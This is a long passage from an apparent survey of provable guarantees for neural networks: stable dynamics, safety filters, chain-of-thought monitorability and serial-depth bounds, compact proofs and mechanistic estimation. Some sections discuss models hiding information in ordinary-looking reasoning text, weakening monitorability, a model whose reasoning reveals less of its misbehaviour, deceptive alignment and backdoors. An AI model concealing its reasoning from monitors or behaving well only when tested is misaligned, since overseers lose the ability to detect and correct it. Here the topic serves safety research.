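Since V falls at a rate of at least αV everywhere, it shrinks at least as fast as e^(−αt). With α = 1, V falls to 1% of its starting value within about 4.6 units of time. The proof needs V to have no flat point away from the origin, because the formula would divide by zero there. Manek and Kolter ensure this by making V convex. Convexity was a drawback for monotone networks, but it is useful here because a convex function is flat only where it is lowest. They make the weights between layers non-negative, but also feed the input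 directly into every layer through weights of either sign, so V is convex without being monotone. They then cut the function off below its value at the origin and add a small multiple of ‖x‖², which leaves the origin as the only minimum.

The theorem holds for any finite weights, so the model is stable before training. Manek and Kolter plot the orderly motion that random weights produce. They also trained networks on a simulated chain of eight damped pendulums. Over 999 time steps, the error of an ordinary network kept growing. The stable model's error grew at first but fell towards the end, as the model and the simulated chain both settled.

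However, the theorem applies to the network's predictions, not to the system itself. A network of the same design trained on a system that diverges, such as x' = x, would still predict that every trajectory tends to zero, and it would be wrong. *Data-Driven Control with Inherent Lyapunov Stability* (2023) adds a controller, trained jointly with the dynamics model and V. The correction then ensures that the controller stabilises the learned model. Whether it also stabilises the real plant depends on how closely the model matches the plant.

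### Recurrent networks that forget their past

Manek and Kolter's models settle at a single resting point, which does not suit a system that keeps receiving inputs. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, build in a different kind of stability, called contraction. Start two copies of a contracting model in states a and b and feed both the same inputs. After t steps, the distance between their states is at most

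K rᵗ |a − b|

for some fixed K and some r below 1. With K = 1 and r = 0.5, states that start 8 apart are at most 0.25 apart after five steps, whatever the inputs.

The network keeps a memory x and a set of nonlinear units w. Leaving out the terms for the input, each step is

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B w(t),  w(t) = σ(D w(t) + C x(t)).

Because w(t) appears on both sides, the network has to solve an equation at every step, and the design must ensure exactly one solution exists. Consider a single ReLU unit, w = max(0, Dw + b), where b stands for everything else. With D = 0.5 and b = 1, the only solution is w = 2. With D = 2, there are two solutions, 0 and 1, if b = −1, and none if b = 1. For one unit, Revay and colleagues' condition for a unique solution reduces to D < 1.

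Ordinary training could push D to 1 or above. To prevent this, the optimiser adjusts an unrestricted number v, as with the Cayley transform, and a formula such as D = 0.99 − v² keeps D below 1. Revay and colleagues use a similar method for all the weight matrices at once, replacing v² with a matrix multiplied by its own transpose. Every list of numbers that the optimiser can produce then gives a contracting model. The designer can also fix a bound on the model's gain in advance, which the small-gain theorem requires when the model is part of a feedback loop.

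Despite the constraint, the class contains every stable linear system and every deep feed-forward network. Its members can learn by standard gradient descent, whereas earlier methods had to satisfy matrix inequalities at every training step, which limited them to fairly small networks.

The drawback is that contraction erases memory. With K = 1 and r = 0.99, the difference between two states shrinks to about 0.004% of its original size in 1,000 steps. If two input sequences differ only in an early input, the effect of that difference fades in the same way. A controller can often work without retaining early inputs, but an assistant may need to retain an instruction from the first message of a conversation until the last.

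### A final layer that corrects the action

Donti, Roderick and colleagues (2020), in *Enforcing robust control guarantees within neural network policies*, correct a controller's action instead of a prediction. They consider plants such as

x' = Ax + Bu + Gw, with ‖w‖ ≤ ‖Cx + Du‖.

The designer knows all the matrices. The disturbance w can take any value within its bound and may include modelling errors, so the real plant can be nonlinear. Robust control theory supplies a Lyapunov function V = xᵀPx and a linear controller that makes V fall under every permitted disturbance. For each state, the actions that make V fall fast enough form a safe set, which always contains the linear controller's action. A neural network proposes an action, and a final layer replaces it with the nearest action in the safe set.

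In one dimension, let the plant be x' = ax + u + w with |w| ≤ c|x|, and let V = x². Then

V' = 2x(ax + u + w) ≤ 2xu + 2(a + c)x².

To guarantee V' ≤ −αV when x is positive, the action must satisfy

u ≤ −(a + c + α/2) x.

With a = 1, c = 0.5 and α = 1, this becomes u ≤ −2x. At x = 1, the layer leaves a proposal of −3 unchanged and changes a proposal of 0.5 to −2. With an action of −2 and the worst disturbance, x' = 1 − 2 + 0.5 = −0.5, so the state still moves towards zero. For positive x, a single ReLU can implement the layer by setting the final action to û − max(0, û + 2x), where û is the proposal.

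The proof places no condition on û, so it holds for an untrained network and even a sabotaged one. It does depend on a and c. If the true a is 3, the layer still enforces u ≤ −2x, but u = −2x now gives x' = x even without a disturbance, so the state grows exponentially. A disturbance as large as 1.5|x| also breaks the guarantee, since x' can then be as high as 0.5x. In both cases the layer computes the projection correctly, but the set it projects onto is no longer safe.

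Donti and colleagues tested the idea in simulation. They trained networks with and without the final layer by reinforcement learning and compared them with the robust linear controller. The figures below are average costs, so lower is better:

| Plant | Disturbance | Linear controller | Network alone | Network with final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random synthetic plant | Normal | 253 | 21 | 33 |
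| | Worst case | 1,009 | unstable | 2,321 |
| Pole balanced on a cart | Normal | 10.2 | 7.2 | 8.4 |
| | Worst case | 42.2 | 172.1 | 16.3 |
| Quadrotor | Normal | 13.8 | 7.7 | 8.3 |
| | Worst case | 64.8 | 137.6 | 26.5 |
| Small power grid | Normal | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| | Worst case | 0.99 | unstable | 8.91 |

The layer kept every plant stable, even during training, and added little to the control cost in normal conditions. But on the power grid under the worst disturbance, the network with the layer had nine times the control cost of the linear controller.

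For the cart and the quadrotor, the bounds on modelling errors hold only near the balanced position, so Donti and colleagues started every run in a smaller region around that position. Since V can only fall, no run that began there could leave the area where the bounds hold.

### Filters that learn the disturbance

Later safety filters use the same idea to keep a system inside a permitted region. The designer chooses a function h that is positive inside the region and zero at its edge. The filter changes each command as little as possible while ensuring, for example, that h' ≥ −h. As h approaches zero, the rate at which it may fall also approaches zero, so h never becomes negative.

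The filter depends on a model of how the plant will respond, and a poor model makes it either unsafe or overly cautious. Suppose h is a drone's distance from a wall and h' = u + d, where d is the effect of the wind. A learned model estimates d = −2 with an error of at most 0.5. At a distance of 1, the filter must allow for d = −2.5, so it requires u to be at least 1.5. With an error bound of 2, it would require u to be at least 3. A better estimate therefore lets the filter interfere less.

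*Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that updates both the disturbance estimate and its error bound during flight. A neural network learns the disturbance from flight data and updates twice a second. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, recalculates the error bound ten times a second from the network's recent mistakes. The filter corrects the command 100 times a second. In a physical test, a 38-gram quadrotor flew a figure of eight between two obstacles in a wind of 7.6 metres per second. The method needed no training flights beforehand, whereas Neural-Fly, an earlier system for flying in strong wind, needed about 12 minutes of flight data.

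The guarantee still has conditions. According to Pan and colleagues, earlier adaptive filters usually assumed that the disturbance was a known matrix multiplied by unknown constants, and lost their guarantee if the matrix was inaccurate. The new filter makes the weaker assumption that the dynamics and the trajectory are Lipschitz, and its guarantee is only probabilistic. An error bound that holds with 95% confidence at each prediction can still fail at some point in a long flight, although one failure need not cause a collision.

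Language models can have hard output constraints too. A program can assign zero probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that would break a chosen format, then rescale the rest. Suppose a model gives "approve" a probability of 0.2, "refuse" 0.1 and everything else 0.7. If the format allows only the first two, their probabilities become 2/3 and 1/3. The output then has the right format whatever the model's weights are, but approving may still be the wrong decision.

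*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) tries to constrain the content as well. It treats a conversation as a trajectory that must stay within bounds. One model proposes a reply, and a second checks it against written constraints and can block it, ask for another or redirect the conversation. The paper describes using the system for small talk, for autism therapy at home and for calming pupils in schools. It does not claim an absolute formal guarantee, because the checker is uncertain about the state of the conversation and social norms are hard to turn into precise rules. In the one-dimensional example, this would be like running the final layer without a reliable reading of x or an agreed definition of the safe set.

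### A limit on unwritten reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another model can read this text for signs of an intention to misbehave. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call this a promising but imperfect and possibly fragile opportunity for safety. Part of the case for it rests on the architecture, because a transformer must reason in writing on hard enough tasks.

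A transformer processes each token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use what the layers below it have computed for earlier tokens, but nothing from the layers above. A result at the top of the stack can get back to the bottom only if the model writes a token, which becomes part of the input to the next pass. A computation with more successive steps than one pass allows must therefore go through written tokens, and training cannot change this because it does not add layers.

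Complexity theory makes the claim more precise by comparing transformers with circuits of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest chain of gates. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) reviews results showing that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and no written steps is no more powerful than a shallow circuit, whose depth stays constant or grows only like log n with input length n, depending on the assumptions. Li and colleagues proved in 2024 that written steps lift this restriction. A transformer with a fixed number of layers that writes T steps can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve.

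A shallow circuit might be unable to track five different cups in a row through a list of n rearrangements. A person who follows the list takes n steps. A circuit can instead combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes only 10 rounds for a list of 1,000. Circuits of constant depth whose gates count their active inputs form a class called TC⁰, and circuits of logarithmic depth with ordinary two-input gates form NC¹. If the two classes differ, no TC⁰ circuits can track the cups for lists of every length, and neither can a transformer that such circuits can simulate, unless it writes out intermediate steps.

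Planning a series of decisions under uncertainty seems even harder to do in parallel. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that if certain complexity classes differ, no circuit of logarithmic depth and reasonable size can solve the standard version of this problem. In March 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still described the necessary separations between classes as widely believed conjectures.

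Constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates provably cannot tell whether a long input has an odd or even number of ones, unless the circuits are enormous. Li and colleagues showed that transformers with fixed depth and fixed numerical precision that write no intermediate steps can compute only what such circuits of modest size can, so this limit applies to them without relying on a conjecture.

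But all these theorems concern inputs of unlimited length. A model that performs thousands of successive operations in each pass has more than enough depth for the 10 rounds that 1,000 rearrangements require. Drawing conclusions about a particular model requires measuring its depth.

### Counting the steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define opaque serial depth as the longest chain of basic operations between two points that a person can read. A basic operation takes at most two numbers, so adding up n numbers takes about log₂ n rounds. They illustrate the count with a small network that has one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU units and one output:

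- The first hidden layer multiplies and applies a ReLU, which takes 2 steps.
- The second multiplies, adds four numbers in 2 rounds and applies a ReLU, for 4 steps.
- The output multiplies and adds four numbers, for 3 steps.

The total is 9. Another circuit might compute the same function in fewer steps, and finding the shallowest one is generally intractable. For safety, though, only an upper limit matters, and any circuit that computes the function provides one.

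For Google's Gemma 3 models, the limits range from 4,490 steps for the 1-billion-parameter version to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. Text length has little effect on these limits; doubling it adds only 20 steps in the largest model.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer with L layers, internal width d and text length S:

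depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

with each logarithm rounded up. For 100 layers, a width of 8,192 and about a million tokens, this comes to 100 × (52 + 20 + 17) = 8,900. Doubling the width adds only 400, while doubling the number of layers doubles the total. Sheffield and colleagues found no openly available chain-of-thought model with a depth above 17,000, and the figure has grown slowly in recent years.

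This may be the most practical structural assumption so far. Developers can compute the bound before training, it does not reduce accuracy, and many of the most capable models already satisfy it. The constraints that give Lipschitz and monotone networks their guarantees usually reduce accuracy somewhat.

However, the bound depends on developers keeping the design. Some experimental models reason in lists of numbers that they feed back into themselves without turning them into words. If the 100-layer model did this for 10,000 steps, its opaque depth would rise from 8,900 to 89 million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a memory that stores such numbers between conversations removes the limit. Communication between agents increases the depth only if they exchange unreadable internal states rather than ordinary text.

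Someone also has to decide what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model that drafts many tokens at once and refines them over several rounds, passes information from each round to the next. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, put its depth at no more than 608,016 if people cannot interpret that information. This is 28.6 times the figure for the comparable Gemma 4 model. If people can interpret it, the limit is 23,571, only 1.1 times as high. (These figures come from an automatic calculator, which gives higher totals than counting by hand.)

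### Harder problems at a similar depth

Recent models can do much more without writing out their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

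One of the institute's tests uses mathematics problems that models must solve without writing out their working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes. The hardest problems earlier models could solve took students about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty and do not translate directly into steps of computation.

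Astra's depth has not risen to match. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. They think greater depth may still explain part of the change, since the models just before Astra could have been shallower than GPT-4, which would make Astra two or three times as deep as its predecessors. Even a threefold increase would leave much of the change unexplained, though nobody knows how the difficulty of a problem scales with the depth it needs.

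A likely explanation is that newer models achieve more in each step. Adding the numbers from 1 to 1,000 one at a time takes 999 successive additions, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the same answer in three operations. The bound on serial depth limits how many successive operations a model can perform, but not how much each one accomplishes, so better training can reduce the number of problems that require the model to write out intermediate steps.

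The bound was probably never the main reason earlier models wrote out their reasoning. If a model of similar depth can solve a 40-minute problem without writing, the older models may have failed on a 10-minute problem because they lacked skill rather than layers. A guarantee would last through further training only if the failure came from a lack of layers.

Developers can also deliberately reduce written reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues discuss training a model to do the work of several written steps in a single pass. This leaves the measured depth unchanged because the number of layers stays the same. The 17,000-step limit would still be correct if a model of that depth went from writing ten pages of reasoning to one.

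Many harmful actions may not require a long computation. Planning a complicated fraud over several weeks probably does, but giving a slightly wrong answer or leaving out a warning may take very few steps. The bound therefore gives no reason to expect such actions to leave a trace in the text.

### What the written reasoning has to contain

Even when a model has to write, the bound requires only that information pass through the tokens. The text need not describe the computation faithfully, or even make sense to a reader. Suppose a calculation takes two passes and its intermediate result is 7. The first pass must write something that lets the second continue as if it had received the 7. The text could be "so we have 7", but any other text would work if the model had learned to interpret it in the second pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that transformers can in principle conceal information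 in ordinary-looking text.

The reason to expect "so we have 7" is that language models first learn to imitate human writing, so they tend to use words in their usual senses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a natural-language prior and note that later training on difficult problems rewards the model for writing whatever helps it reach the right answer. They judge that imitation has had the greater influence so far, but much more training on difficult problems could reverse this. Developers therefore impose the depth limit as a structure, whereas researchers infer from experiments that the text is readable, and further training can undo that readability.

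Sheffield and colleagues accept this gap in their own measure. They count text as readable if the model began by learning to produce human language, even if its reasoning later becomes garbled. This rule lets them compute depth before training, but it also means a model can keep a low depth score while its reasoning becomes impossible to follow. They therefore recommend that developers report depth alongside direct tests of how much the text reveals.

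Some experimental evidence suggests that models are easier to monitor when they must reason in writing to do a task well. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite studies in which models struggled to hide such reasoning from a monitor while still completing the task. But Guan, Wang and colleagues, who developed several of the standard tests, warn in *Monitoring Monitorability* that changes in training methods, data or scale could weaken this advantage. OpenAI's tests already show a decline in Astra, whose written reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models, according to safety documentation quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

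## The case for structure found by interpretability

Developers train the most capable models without the constraints described in the last three sections, apart from the limit on serial depth. Nobody can impose a structure on a model that already exists, but training may have produced some structure in it. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find that structure by working out, from a network's weights and internal activity, how it reaches its answers.

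The argument that learned models contain structure starts from the fact that nearly every setting of a language model's weights produces gibberish. If a trained model correctly adds numbers that never appeared together in training, chance is a poor explanation. Some fact about its weights must account for the success, and far fewer models share that fact than share the architecture. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, calls a general version of this idea the no-coincidence principle. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the researcher Michael Winer explains that if a network behaves in a way that a simple estimate would not predict, there must be a structural reason.

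Using interpretability to find structure in a trained model does not reduce its accuracy, because the model stays unchanged. The structure might also be directly relevant to a harm such as lying, if it correctly explained what determines the model's answers to users. A Lipschitz bound limits only how fast an output changes as the input changes, regardless of what the output is about.

### From a finding to a premise

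A typical finding is that one part of a network picks out the largest number in a list and another part copies it to the output. Researchers support such a claim by inspecting weights, recording internal activity and altering parts of the network to see whether the output changes as expected, but these methods do not cover untested inputs.

To serve as a premise for a guarantee, an interpretability finding has to be written as a claim about the weights with an explicit tolerance, such as "this matrix equals a simple matrix plus an error no larger than 13". A computer can check that claim, so the structure is verified rather than only inferred. Someone must then prove that every network that satisfies the claim has the desired property.

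Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a neat way to do both at once. They write a program C that takes the weights of any network with a given architecture and returns a number. They prove, once, that for every such network M,

C(M) ≤ the average score of M over all inputs.

Running C on a trained network then gives a guaranteed minimum for the network's score. The interpretation guides the design of C but is not a premise of the proof, so if the interpretation is wrong, the minimum is still valid but too low to be useful. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) accordingly treats the method as a way to grade explanations that researchers obtained by other means.

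The length of the proof is roughly the number of operations C performs. A compact proof takes far fewer operations than running the network on every input.

### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has one layer with one attention head, which scores each number in the list, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the numbers' contributions. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of lists.

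The models find the largest number in a list by attending more to larger numbers and copying what they attend to. Raising a number by 1 raises its attention score by about 1.24, which multiplies its weight by about 3.44. Each number then raises the score of the matching answer by about 21.7 more than the scores of other answers, multiplied by its attention weight. In the list 61, 61, 61, 63, the largest number gets 80% of the attention, so 63 beats 61 by about (0.8 − 0.2) × 21.7, or 13. In the list 62, 62, 62, 63, it gets only 53% and wins by about 1.5. A direct path from the last number to the output, which bypasses attention, has entries of about 2.5 on average, so it could overturn the closer result. A proof has to put an upper limit on how often that happens.

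The brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴ lists, about 16.8 million. It gives the exact accuracy and takes about 2⁴⁷ operations. Gross and colleagues chose lists of four because each extra number multiplies the count of lists by 64, which made brute force infeasible for longer ones.

A shorter proof uses the way attention combines its inputs. Fix the largest number m, the last number q and a wrong answer w. Let aᵢ be the attention score of the number in position i, let vᵢ be how much its vote favours w over m, and let d be how much the direct path does. The lead of w over m is the weighted average of the vᵢ, plus d. Multiplying by the positive number Σ e^(aᵢ) does not change its sign, so w loses exactly when

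Σ e^(aᵢ)(vᵢ + d) < 0.

This sum has one term for each position. If we ignore for now the small effect of a number's position in the list, the sum for (m, b, c, q) is T(m) + T(b) + T(c) + T(q), which is halfway between the sums for (m, b, b, q) and (m, c, c, q). If the network gets both of those lists right, both sums are negative for every w. Their average is then negative too, so the network must also get (m, b, c, q) right.

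The proof therefore only has to check lists with at most three different numbers, which come from about 87,000 combinations. It accounts for the effect of position by assuming the worst possible order. It takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3%. Gross and colleagues call it the cubic proof because the number of operations grows with the cube of the range of numbers.

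Even shorter proofs are too short to check every combination of three numbers, so they rely more on the interpretation. For example, because attention falls off quickly, they group together all numbers well below the largest and assume the most harmful contribution that any of them could make to the output.

Such shortcuts lose information. Suppose a proof needs the minimum of f + g, where f = 10y and g = −10y + z, with y equal to 0 or 1 and z equal to −1 or 1. The true minimum is −1. Minimising f and g separately gives 0 − 11 = −11, because the two minima use different values of y. The remedy is to move the average of g over z, which is −10y, into f. Then f becomes zero, only z is left of g, and the separate minima add up to −1. This "mean+diff trick" doubled the guaranteed accuracy of one proof without adding noticeably to its length:

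| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic, with mean+diff | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without it | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Simplified attention scores | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Simplified attention scores, cruder error bound | 2²² | 28.4% |
| Simplified direct path | 2²¹ | 63.3% |
| Simplified direct path, cruder error bound | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

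Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. They quantified how much understanding each one used by counting the values it left to be measured. Brute force left about a billion, the cubic proof about 16,000, and the shorter proofs between 4,000 and 8,000. More understanding was associated with shorter proofs. Among proofs of the same length, the bound tended to be tighter for networks that fitted the interpretation more closely.

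The bounds are still much looser than safety would require. The cubic proof guarantees only that the network fails on at most 4.7% of lists, nearly sixty times the average failure rate of 0.08%. That gap may be tolerable for accuracy on a toy task, but not for a failure that must happen less than once in a million uses.

### Small errors without a pattern

The proof in the last row of the table certifies only about 57 of 16.8 million lists, even though the networks get nearly all of them right. It certifies so few because it has to assume the worst case for everything the interpretation leaves out.

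The attention scores show how this happens. They come from a matrix with one dominant component, about 600 times stronger than the next, which makes the model attend more to larger numbers. Dropping the other components changes very little. However, the matrix is the product of four others, and a shorter proof would simplify those before multiplying them. Each simplification introduces a small error. Gross and colleagues had no short argument that these errors would not reinforce one another, so they had to allow for the possibility. The resulting upper bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee trivial.

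Suppose 100 parts of a network each contribute an error of 0.1, either up or down. If the signs are unrelated, the total error is usually about 1. If nothing is known about the signs, a proof must allow for a total of 10. Each layer may also amplify the errors of the one before, so the gap between the usual error and the proven bound can grow exponentially with the number of layers, much as the product of layer constants did for Lipschitz bounds.

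Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short, understandable reason why such noise stays small. If they are right, better interpretability tools will not solve the problem in those cases, because there is no such reason to find.

### One task, several explanations

A follow-up applied compact proofs to a disputed question about small networks trained to take two members of a mathematical group and output their combination. A group is a set whose members combine in pairs according to certain rules. Examples include the hours on a clock and the 120 ways to rearrange five objects.

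*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) concluded that such a network turns each member into a matrix, multiplies the matrices and reads the answer from the product. On a clock, the matrices are rotations of 30 degrees per hour. Nine hours plus five is 270 + 150 = 420 degrees, which is the same as 60 degrees, or two o'clock. The Fourier method from the opening section is a special case of this method. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) recreated the experiments for rearrangements of five and six objects and concluded instead that the networks use cosets, the equal blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one.

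*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) found that both accounts had missed much of the internal structure. It proposed a more complete explanation and tested it with compact proofs, which gave useful bounds for a large fraction of the networks. Many of the networks for which the proofs failed did not fit the explanation at all.

Two careful teams had therefore published incomplete accounts of the same kind of network, and a proof was a stricter test than the evidence either team had used. The failures are also evidence against universality, the hypothesis that networks trained on the same task learn the same algorithm. If universality held exactly, one explanation could serve as a premise for every network trained on that task, but as it is, someone has to check each network.

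No one seems to have produced compact proofs for models of a useful size. The networks that Gross and colleagues studied lack feed-forward and normalisation layers, which language models usually have.

### Estimates instead of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case arguments about noise with typical-case ones. ARC has taken this approach. It wants a program that reads a model's weights and estimates how often the model will do something, such as cause a catastrophe, without proving that the estimate is right. ARC used to call these estimates heuristic arguments and now calls them mechanistic estimates.

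Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025), in *Competing with sampling*, give a simple example. A detector flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Each holds with probability one in a million, and the structure of the model indicates that they are independent, so the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this probability by running the model on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million.

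The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. A proof that did not assume independence could guarantee only that the probability is at most one in a million. ARC accepts the risk of error to get estimates that remain informative where bounds become trivial.

"Mechanistic" has no formal definition, but the working rule is never to assume that untested cases resemble tested ones. Suppose a rough argument suggests that a function of n-bit inputs has an average output of 0, but the function returns 1 on each of 100 tested inputs. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, because it would still treat the untested inputs as averaging 0 until an explanation for the pattern was found. ARC wants estimates that don't extrapolate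 from passed tests because of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing other goals, and so may pass every test.

Neyman and colleagues state their aim as the "matching sampling principle". According to this principle, every architecture has a mechanistic estimator that, given a suitable explanation of the weights, is at least as accurate as random sampling in comparable time. The explanation may be about as long as the list of weights, and humans need not understand it. Averaging 1/ε² random runs of a model gives a squared error of about ε² times the variance of its output. With ε = 0.01, 10,000 runs give an error of about 1% of the output's standard deviation.

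The earliest version had a loophole, since the explanation could just contain the answer. The current version requires estimates that are good on average across many randomly chosen questions about the same weights. It still gives no method for finding the explanation. Many cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that its finished code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs, and undetectable backdoors in networks raise a related worry. ARC therefore plans to record structure as it forms, by running a second program alongside training.

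### Random networks and trained ones

ARC's clearest success is with untrained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) estimates the average output of plain ReLU networks with random weights when the inputs are normally distributed. ARC's method propagates summary statistics through the network one layer at a time. For example, if the input to a ReLU is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, its output has mean 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Ten thousand random samples would give this mean only to within about 0.006.

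The next layer adds up many such outputs, so their means, variances and covariances determine the mean and variance of its inputs. Those inputs are not exactly normal, so the method corrects for this using cumulants, further statistics that describe how lopsided or heavy-tailed the inputs' distribution is. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) compares the approach to calculating an integral from a formula instead of averaging the function at random points.

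For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. It did even better on rare events. With the computation needed for N random runs, it sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N to within 30%, while those runs would usually produce no such event. ARC has since opened a public contest to improve on these algorithms, using networks with eight hidden layers (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026, *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). Similar methods work for random logic formulas and random matrices, but Hilton, Robinson and colleagues (2026) note in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* that none of those problems has learned parameters either.

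Trained networks are much harder. The random networks above have over 300,000 weights, whereas the largest trained network in Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* that ARC more or less fully understands has 32. AlgZoo is a collection of tiny networks that perform simple tasks. One family reads a sequence of numbers and reports the position of the second largest:

- A network with 10 weights handles sequences of two. ARC worked out from the weights that it errs about once in 13,000 sequences, which is very close to the measured rate.
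- A network with 32 weights handles sequences of three and is 98.5% accurate. By exploiting approximate symmetries in the weights, ARC's estimates roughly matched the efficiency of sampling.
- A network with 432 weights handles sequences of ten and is 95.3% accurate. ARC has no estimate for it that competes with sampling.

ARC does understand parts of the largest of these. Two of its 16 units, for instance, keep track of the maximum so far. At each step the new values are approximately

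p′ = max(0, p + r),  r′ = max(0, x − p − r).

For the inputs 0.3, 1.2 and 0.7, starting from zero, the sum p + r takes the values 0.3, 1.2 and 1.2. ARC found similar roles for three more units and used the same idea to hand-build a larger network that is 99% accurate. Most of the other 11 units have denser connections that ARC could not interpret. The descriptions of the five units are approximate, and the errors matter more as the units become more complex. ARC says matching sampling on this network would be a major research breakthrough.

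Winer acknowledges that ARC does not yet fully understand how to turn learned structure into better estimates in even one non-trivial case, and says that continued failure on simple examples would be a huge red flag.

The latest result is also negative. ARC wanted to replace the vague word "mechanistic" with something formal, so it conjectured that some estimator always beats sampling by a little. Sampling's squared error after m samples is proportional to 1/m, so the sum of these errors over m grows without limit. ARC looked for estimators whose squared errors have a finite sum and found them for several random problems. But Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general claim, which they verified in the proof checker Lean. The counterexample does not refute the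 matching sampling principle, which requires only that an estimator do as well as sampling, and Hilton and colleagues call it a small negative update about their wider agenda. However, it removes one way of finding mechanistic estimators automatically, which was to have AI systems search for anything that beats sampling.

### Rare outputs in language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) compares several methods, of two kinds, on small language models. One kind, importance sampling, searches for inputs that make the rare output more likely, then corrects for having chosen them. If the search makes an input a thousand times more common than it really is, that input counts for a thousandth as much.

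The other kind of method works on the model's internal states. One such method splits each recorded state into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, so 10,000 recorded states yield 100 million artificial ones. This is valid only if the two parts are independent.

Importance sampling did better than the recombination method. On two small transformers, its gradient-guided version had average error scores of 2.2 and 3.2 over eight types of input, where lower is better. The recombination method scored 3.8 and 4.9, and always giving the same estimate scored 6.5 and 6.9.

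*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes how both kinds of method fail. The search often finds no input that produces the rarest outputs, so the estimate is zero. The recombination method makes the parts uncorrelated but not independent, and it tends to overestimate. For example, if x is −1, 0 or 1 with equal chance, x and x² are uncorrelated, yet x determines x² completely. The 2026 method instead breaks a rare event into stages. If each of nine stages has a one-in-ten chance given the one before, the event has a one-in-a-billion chance, but each stage is common enough to measure.

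The kind of method that scored best in 2024 produces the worst error for safety, which is an estimate of zero for something that can happen. These methods also need a known distribution of inputs, which nobody can write down for a deployed chatbot. Winer would allow developers to learn it from samples, arguing that training may have shaped the model to fool people but has not shaped the users. ARC has spent very little time on this part of the problem.

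### Directions, sparse features and modules

Explaining a large language model one weight at a time is impractical, so researchers look for assumptions that hold for such models in general. Three such assumptions are especially common, and each would support a strong guarantee if it held exactly.

One structural assumption is that a model represents every feature, such as "this text is in French", as a fixed direction d in its internal state h. The strength of the feature is d·h. If the directions were at right angles and a model deceived people only when a "deception" feature was active, a monitor that computed d·h for that feature would detect every case of deception. Subtracting (d·h)d from h would remove the feature from everything the model computed afterwards.

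The clock networks are a counterexample. They represent an hour as an angle, which takes two directions, so no single direction measures how much "nine o'clock" is present. Engels, Michaud and colleagues reported in 2024 that some language models similarly arrange the days of the week in a circle. A monitor can account for a circle that researchers have found, but a guarantee would also have to cover undiscovered shapes.

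Finding the right direction is also difficult, because the usual test can mislead. The test changes the internal state along a direction and checks whether the output changes. Suppose the state has two coordinates, (a, b). The first is 1 for French text and −1 for English, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second is 0 for all normal text, and the output equals b. An experimenter takes the English state (−1, 0) and replaces its component along the diagonal (1, 1) with that of the French state (1, 0). The result is (0, 1), so the output changes from 0 to 1. The experiment appears to show that the diagonal controls how the network responds to French, even though the network's output on normal text does not depend on the language. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this illusion in 2023.

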